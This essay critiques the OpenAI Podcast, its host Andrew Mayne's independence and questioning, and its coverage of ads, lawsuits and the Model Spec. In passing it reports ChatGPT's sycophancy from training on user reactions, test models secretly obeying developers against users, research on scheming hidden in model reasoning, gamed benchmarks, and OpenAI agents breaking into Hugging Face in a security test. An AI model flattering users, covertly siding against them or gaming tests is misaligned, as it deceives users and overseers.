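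OpenAI did not announce a new host either. The show's shortened tagline no longer names Mayne, and the notes for Episode 22 don't mention him. But OpenAI names him in the notes for only eight of the 22 episodes, including Episode 21, so these omissions are very weak evidence that he had left.

OpenAI had another outlet for interviews by this time. TBPN, the talk show it bought in April 2026, airs for three hours every weekday, according to OpenAI's announcement of the purchase. That is about 15 hours in a normal week, nearly as much as the podcast's entire catalogue of sixteen and a half hours. OpenAI released five more podcast episodes between May and July, so the purchase did not immediately displace the podcast. The purchase may have made a long break easier to accept, but OpenAI has not given that as a reason.

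## How freely the host can question the company

Mayne argues that he can question OpenAI freely because he no longer works there. On The Attention Mechanism in June 2025, he said that OpenAI's staff could ask awkward questions too, but that he didn't have to worry about a supervisor complaining afterwards. OpenAI had also urged him to press harder. He added that he would be useful only while he stayed independent. If he is right, the guests' answers should be worth more than ordinary publicity.

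### The objections to Mayne's argument

OpenAI chose Mayne as host and can choose someone else, and his consulting firm lists the company among its clients. If he wants to be asked back, he has a reason to be gentle, even though nobody at OpenAI can discipline him as an employee. Mayne said that he was biased, and he called the invitation "extremely flattering".

Mayne's position outside the company also suits OpenAI. He said that if he asks something stupid, the blame falls on him and not on the communications team, and he joked that OpenAI could disown him as "the chimp that ran into the studio". This makes it easier for OpenAI to tolerate hard questions, which supports his claim that he can ask them, but it doesn't improve the answers.

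Mayne and his co-producer Young both said that OpenAI encouraged harder questions, which makes the claim believable, but the company can withdraw that encouragement at any time. Young said that OpenAI wanted to answer honestly and also didn't want to look as if it was "cutting around the edges of issues". OpenAI needs some hard questions on the show to avoid that impression, but it can do so without hard follow-ups.

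The argument is weakest in assuming that free questions lead to valuable answers. A guest can answer a tough question by repeating the company's position, so Mayne's freedom matters only if he then asks again.

### Control over guests, subjects and editing

Mayne and Young seem to have shaped the questions, at least early on. Mayne credited Young with helping to plan them and joked in Episode 2 that he would like to think Young was "handcrafting every single question" without ChatGPT.

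OpenAI has more control over everything else. Most guests are its own staff, and it publishes the finished recordings. It can therefore avoid a subject without refusing a question, by not making an episode about it. There is no sign that OpenAI has cut any of Mayne's questions, but listeners couldn't tell if it had.

### The promise OpenAI made to TBPN

OpenAI said its agreement to buy the talk show TBPN was "explicitly protecting" the show's editorial independence. The OpenAI Podcast's descriptions and Acast page contain no such promise, so the closest thing to one is Mayne's own account.

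| | TBPN | OpenAI Podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Joined OpenAI with the purchase | A former employee |
| Reports to | Chris Lehane, chief global affairs officer | Not stated |
| Who chooses guests | TBPN, according to OpenAI | Not stated |
| Promise of editorial independence | Yes | None in its descriptions |
| Format | Live | Recorded and edited |

TBPN's hosts therefore have a superior at OpenAI and a public promise that outsiders can hold the company to, while Mayne has neither. TBPN's live format probably helps too. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* quotes co-host John Coogan as saying "we don't need to run anything through anyone". Altman said he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI.

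There are good reasons for doubt. Altman invested in Coogan's first company, and the two had known each other for about 13 years. TBPN had hoped to triple its advertising revenue to $15 million in 2026, but its advertising business was to wind down, which would leave the show more dependent on its owner. OpenAI also planned to use the team's marketing skills outside the show. Axios questioned whether competitors would still give TBPN interviews, and suggested that it might end up talking mainly to OpenAI's partners and investors. The OpenAI Podcast's outside guests already come mainly from those groups.

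Hunt (2026), in *OpenAI's TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing into one*, is more relaxed about ownership, and argues that audiences don't care who pays as long as people they trust keep making something worthwhile. Hunt runs media at HubSpot, a software company that has bought several publications and so has an obvious interest in that view. Even Hunt thinks the usual ways of making money from a small audience, such as branded content, make independence hard to sustain. Hunt's argument about trust also fits the podcast less well, because TBPN had earned its audience's trust before OpenAI bought it, whereas the podcast has belonged to OpenAI from the start.

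### The lawsuit and the date of GPT-5

In Episode 1, Mayne was able to raise a sensitive subject. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for using its articles to train AI models, and wanted a court to make the company keep ChatGPT users' records beyond the usual 30 days. Altman called the demand a "crazy overreach" and expected OpenAI to win, according to a news report carried by the brokerage Webull.

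Altman's answer was close to what OpenAI had already published, and seems to have added mainly the word "crazy". Earlier that month, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had called the demand "an overreach" in the company's response.

Days later, Altman and Lightcap made the same complaint at a New York Times event. One of the interviewers recalls in Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics* that the two executives came on stage early, apparently hoping to rattle the hosts. Altman objected that the newspaper wanted OpenAI to keep even chats that users had asked it to delete. According to PC Gamer, one of the journalists replied that it must be hard when someone does something with your data that you don't want. This summed up the Times's side of the lawsuit. The hosts had no part in the case, but they were hardly neutral, since they were appearing at the newspaper's own event.

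Mayne was proudest of getting a date for GPT-5 out of Altman. Tom's Guide wrote that Altman had "parroted what we've already been hearing for a while". Altman was more informative about how OpenAI decides on releases. According to BriefRead's *Sam Altman on AGI, GPT-5, and what's next*, he said that OpenAI was unsure when to release a new model and when to keep improving an old one, and whether to number the updates 5.1, 5.2 and so on. OpenAI later released GPT-5.1.

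### Flattery and jobs

Mayne's best follow-up in the early episodes came in Episode 2 (OpenAI, 2025), released that July. He asked about the sycophancy incident, when an update made ChatGPT far too flattering. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained that OpenAI trains its models partly on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up. The model learns to give answers that earn more positive reactions, and because people tend to like praise, giving those reactions too much weight makes the model too flattering.

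Chen then praised OpenAI's response, saying that a small fraction of heavy users had noticed the problem and that the company had dealt with it seriously. Mayne supported him, adding that an explanation had appeared within about 48 hours. But Mayne then raised the underlying incentive. He said social media companies make money by keeping people online to see advertisements, and asked how OpenAI weighed pleasing people against helping them.

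Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that people use the product to get things done, and that OpenAI doesn't optimise for the time they spend on it but does care whether they still come back three months later. His answer was incomplete, because flattery might bring people back too. Mayne moved on to accusations that ChatGPT was "woke", though he later asked about the relationships people form with it.

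Mayne was gentler about jobs in Episode 3. He brought up the worry that companies would need fewer software developers, then answered it himself by saying the world would never be done writing software. Lightcap agreed and said a shortage of talented people holds back economic growth. Neither estimated how many developers might lose work.

Mayne asked better questions when he drew on his own consulting. He said a drug company he had worked with found the models good at suggesting ideas but still had to wait for laboratory work and clinical trials. He asked what else might slow things down. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, said expert judgment would remain essential and suggested AI could also improve how trials enrol patients.

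### Advertising, eight months apart

Mayne spent more than four minutes of Episode 1 asking Altman about advertising. According to *Inside OpenAI: Sam Altman Speaks Out*, an unsigned summary that appears to cover the episode, Altman favoured a product that users pay for, to avoid conflicts of interest. The summary is imprecise, so Altman may have been more open to advertising than it suggests.

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and Mayne interviewed Asad Awan, one of the people in charge of them, for OpenAI's *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). He opened with "why ads? Why now?" but never mentioned what Altman had told him about ads. Asking about Altman's comments was an obvious step, since Mayne had discussed ads with both men on the same show. He also didn't ask how much money OpenAI expected to make from the ads.

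Mayne did ask one excellent question about keeping advertisements separate from answers. He said this was easy to promise now, but asked whether the separation would survive ten years, once a whole division was in charge of advertising revenue. Awan replied that OpenAI was "in the business of trust" and that a company with the right incentives couldn't drift. This more or less assumes the conclusion, since Mayne had asked how the new incentive of advertising revenue would affect the company. Mayne then asked which users would see advertisements.

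Mayne followed up more persistently on how the system works. He established that the model has no information about which advertisement is on the screen unless the user presses a button to ask about it. He also asked how OpenAI recognises the sensitive conversations in which it doesn't show advertisements. Awan said staff write detailed definitions of subjects such as health and politics, and that a model checks each conversation against them.

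Awan also described the ranking that OpenAI uses to settle arguments, which goes further than the three commitments it published. User trust comes first, followed by value to the user, value to the advertiser and revenue. Awan counts an advertisement as a failure if it is so well chosen that someone buys the product and then wonders whether the phone was listening. The user got something useful, but the advertisement damaged trust.

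Awan was less definite about how the advertisements would look. OpenAI had debated whether to blend them in or set them clearly apart, and had started with the "conservative" option. He expected the format to change, but not the principle of keeping advertisements distinct from answers. Mayne didn't ask how far the blending might go.

When criticism came up, Mayne tended to help Awan answer it. He invited Awan to speak directly to listeners who had written "no ads" in the comments. He also mentioned that competitors had been making fun of the idea of advertising. After Awan replied, Mayne added that it is easier to do without ads when you don't serve hundreds of millions of free users, which is a reasonable point but one Awan could have made himself.

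By May 2026 OpenAI planned to extend the test to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. None of the nine later episodes is about advertising, so Mayne has not had a full episode to compare Awan's promises with the results.

### The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

A mild disagreement about Santa Claus led to the most revealing answer in the transcribed episodes. In OpenAI's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026), the researcher Jason Wolfe discussed the company's public document on how its models should behave. If someone asks whether Santa is real, the model should stay a little vague in case the person is a child. Mayne objected that "the model should never lie at all" sounded like a very good rule.

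Wolfe said that OpenAI had probably once allowed white lies and now ruled them out. He then described a more serious problem. Earlier versions of the Spec told models to keep developers' instructions secret by default. Developers are businesses that build their own services on OpenAI's models, and one might not want its customer service bot to read out its instructions. But in controlled tests, some models secretly followed a developer's instructions when these conflicted with the user's. OpenAI had not seen this in public use. It changed the Spec so that honesty now ranks above confidentiality.

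Mayne replied with a joke about *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film in which a ship's computer turns on its crew, and asked how the team's meetings worked. He could have asked how often the models had done this, or whether the new rule had stopped it.

Even so, Wolfe's account is valuable because he explained why the rule had changed and admitted that his team thought it had already found all the ways its policies might clash. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, opens instead with the case for giving many people access to AI. A patient reader could also compare versions of the Spec itself on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

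He was also frank about his research on scheming, in which a model deceives people strategically. Some behaviour looks harmless, or like a simple mistake, until researchers read the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. Wolfe said that OpenAI works hard not to train models on how that reasoning looks, so that the reasoning stays honest.

Mayne then asked how the Spec differs from the constitution that Anthropic, a rival AI company, wrote for its model Claude. Wolfe thought the two would usually lead to the same behaviour. In his reading, OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly to tell people what to expect, while Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly to teach Claude what it is and how to relate to the world. He thought both kinds of document could be useful.

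This comparison is generous, but it overstates the difference. Wolfe had explained that OpenAI trains its reasoning models on some policies taken directly from the Spec, so the Spec is partly a teaching document too. Mayne didn't point this out, and nobody from Anthropic was there to give its side.

Wolfe also compared the Spec's goals with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which tell robots to obey people, avoid harming them and protect themselves. The Spec's counterpart to self-protection is maintaining "OpenAI's license to operate". Mayne didn't ask what a model should do when protecting its maker's business conflicts with helping a user.

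### Biological risk and tests that models can game

Almost six of Episode 16's 44 minutes are about biological risk and safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported OpenAI's case for the models released that day, including its figure of 10 to 15 years for a new drug to get from first target to approval. The guests, who help build those models, also had to explain why OpenAI wouldn't give them to everyone.

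According to *AI for Life Sciences* (2026), a listener's summary, the speakers said that the early steps of making a medicine can look the same as those of making something dangerous, so a filter that checks only the user's request can't reliably distinguish them. OpenAI therefore wants to verify organisations and trace the materials they use, which should also mean fewer needless refusals for legitimate scientists.

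In its biodefense plan, OpenAI also promises trusted access and strong safeguards. The guests' explanation helps show why a company might check who is asking as well as what they ask. But the summary leaves out the host's questions, so it doesn't show how hard he pressed the guests. No outside biosecurity expert took part to say whether the checks would be enough.

In Episode 21, Mayne and Tejal Patwardhan, who leads OpenAI's team for testing its most advanced models, discussed how benchmarks can break or "get gamed". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. It becomes less useful when most models do well on it, or when the answers have leaked into their training data.

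In February 2026, two OpenAI researchers had already said on an outside podcast, Latent Space, that a popular coding benchmark was no longer reliable for both reasons (*SWE-Bench-Dead*, 2026), so the staff's willingness to discuss flawed tests didn't depend on having a company show. Patwardhan's episode is broader, with chapters on voice and vision models and on testing models with real scientific work.

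### How outsiders use the episodes

Reporters and listeners often treat the show as a source on OpenAI's plans. Search Engine Land, which covers search marketing, used Episode 13 to tell advertisers what to expect from ChatGPT. The Keyword highlighted Awan's idea that a shop owner might one day run a whole campaign by describing the goal to ChatGPT. These readers needed to know the company's own view.

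Drawing on Episode 2, Tom's Guide reported that the day before ChatGPT's release, staff disagreed about launching it, after the model gave acceptable answers to only five of ten test questions. Insiders are well placed to tell this sort of story, and it doesn't make OpenAI look especially confident.

One listener who wanted to refer back to the discussion of jobs in Episode 3 made a transcript with rough timestamps and posted it for others to use. The summary of Episode 16 sensibly treats the company's show as a set of claims to check. It ends with a list of things to verify, including whether anyone can reproduce a laboratory result that OpenAI obtained with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

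### The Hugging Face break-in

The podcast has not covered the July 2026 cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About a month earlier, Mayne and Patwardhan had discussed how OpenAI tests its models.

OpenAI's leaders talked about the break-in with outside interviewers, but the company's own podcast released nothing in the four months after mid-July. Mayne therefore had no later episode in which to raise or avoid the subject. Still, OpenAI had released earlier episodes on the same day as its product announcements, so it had plenty of time to make one about the break-in.
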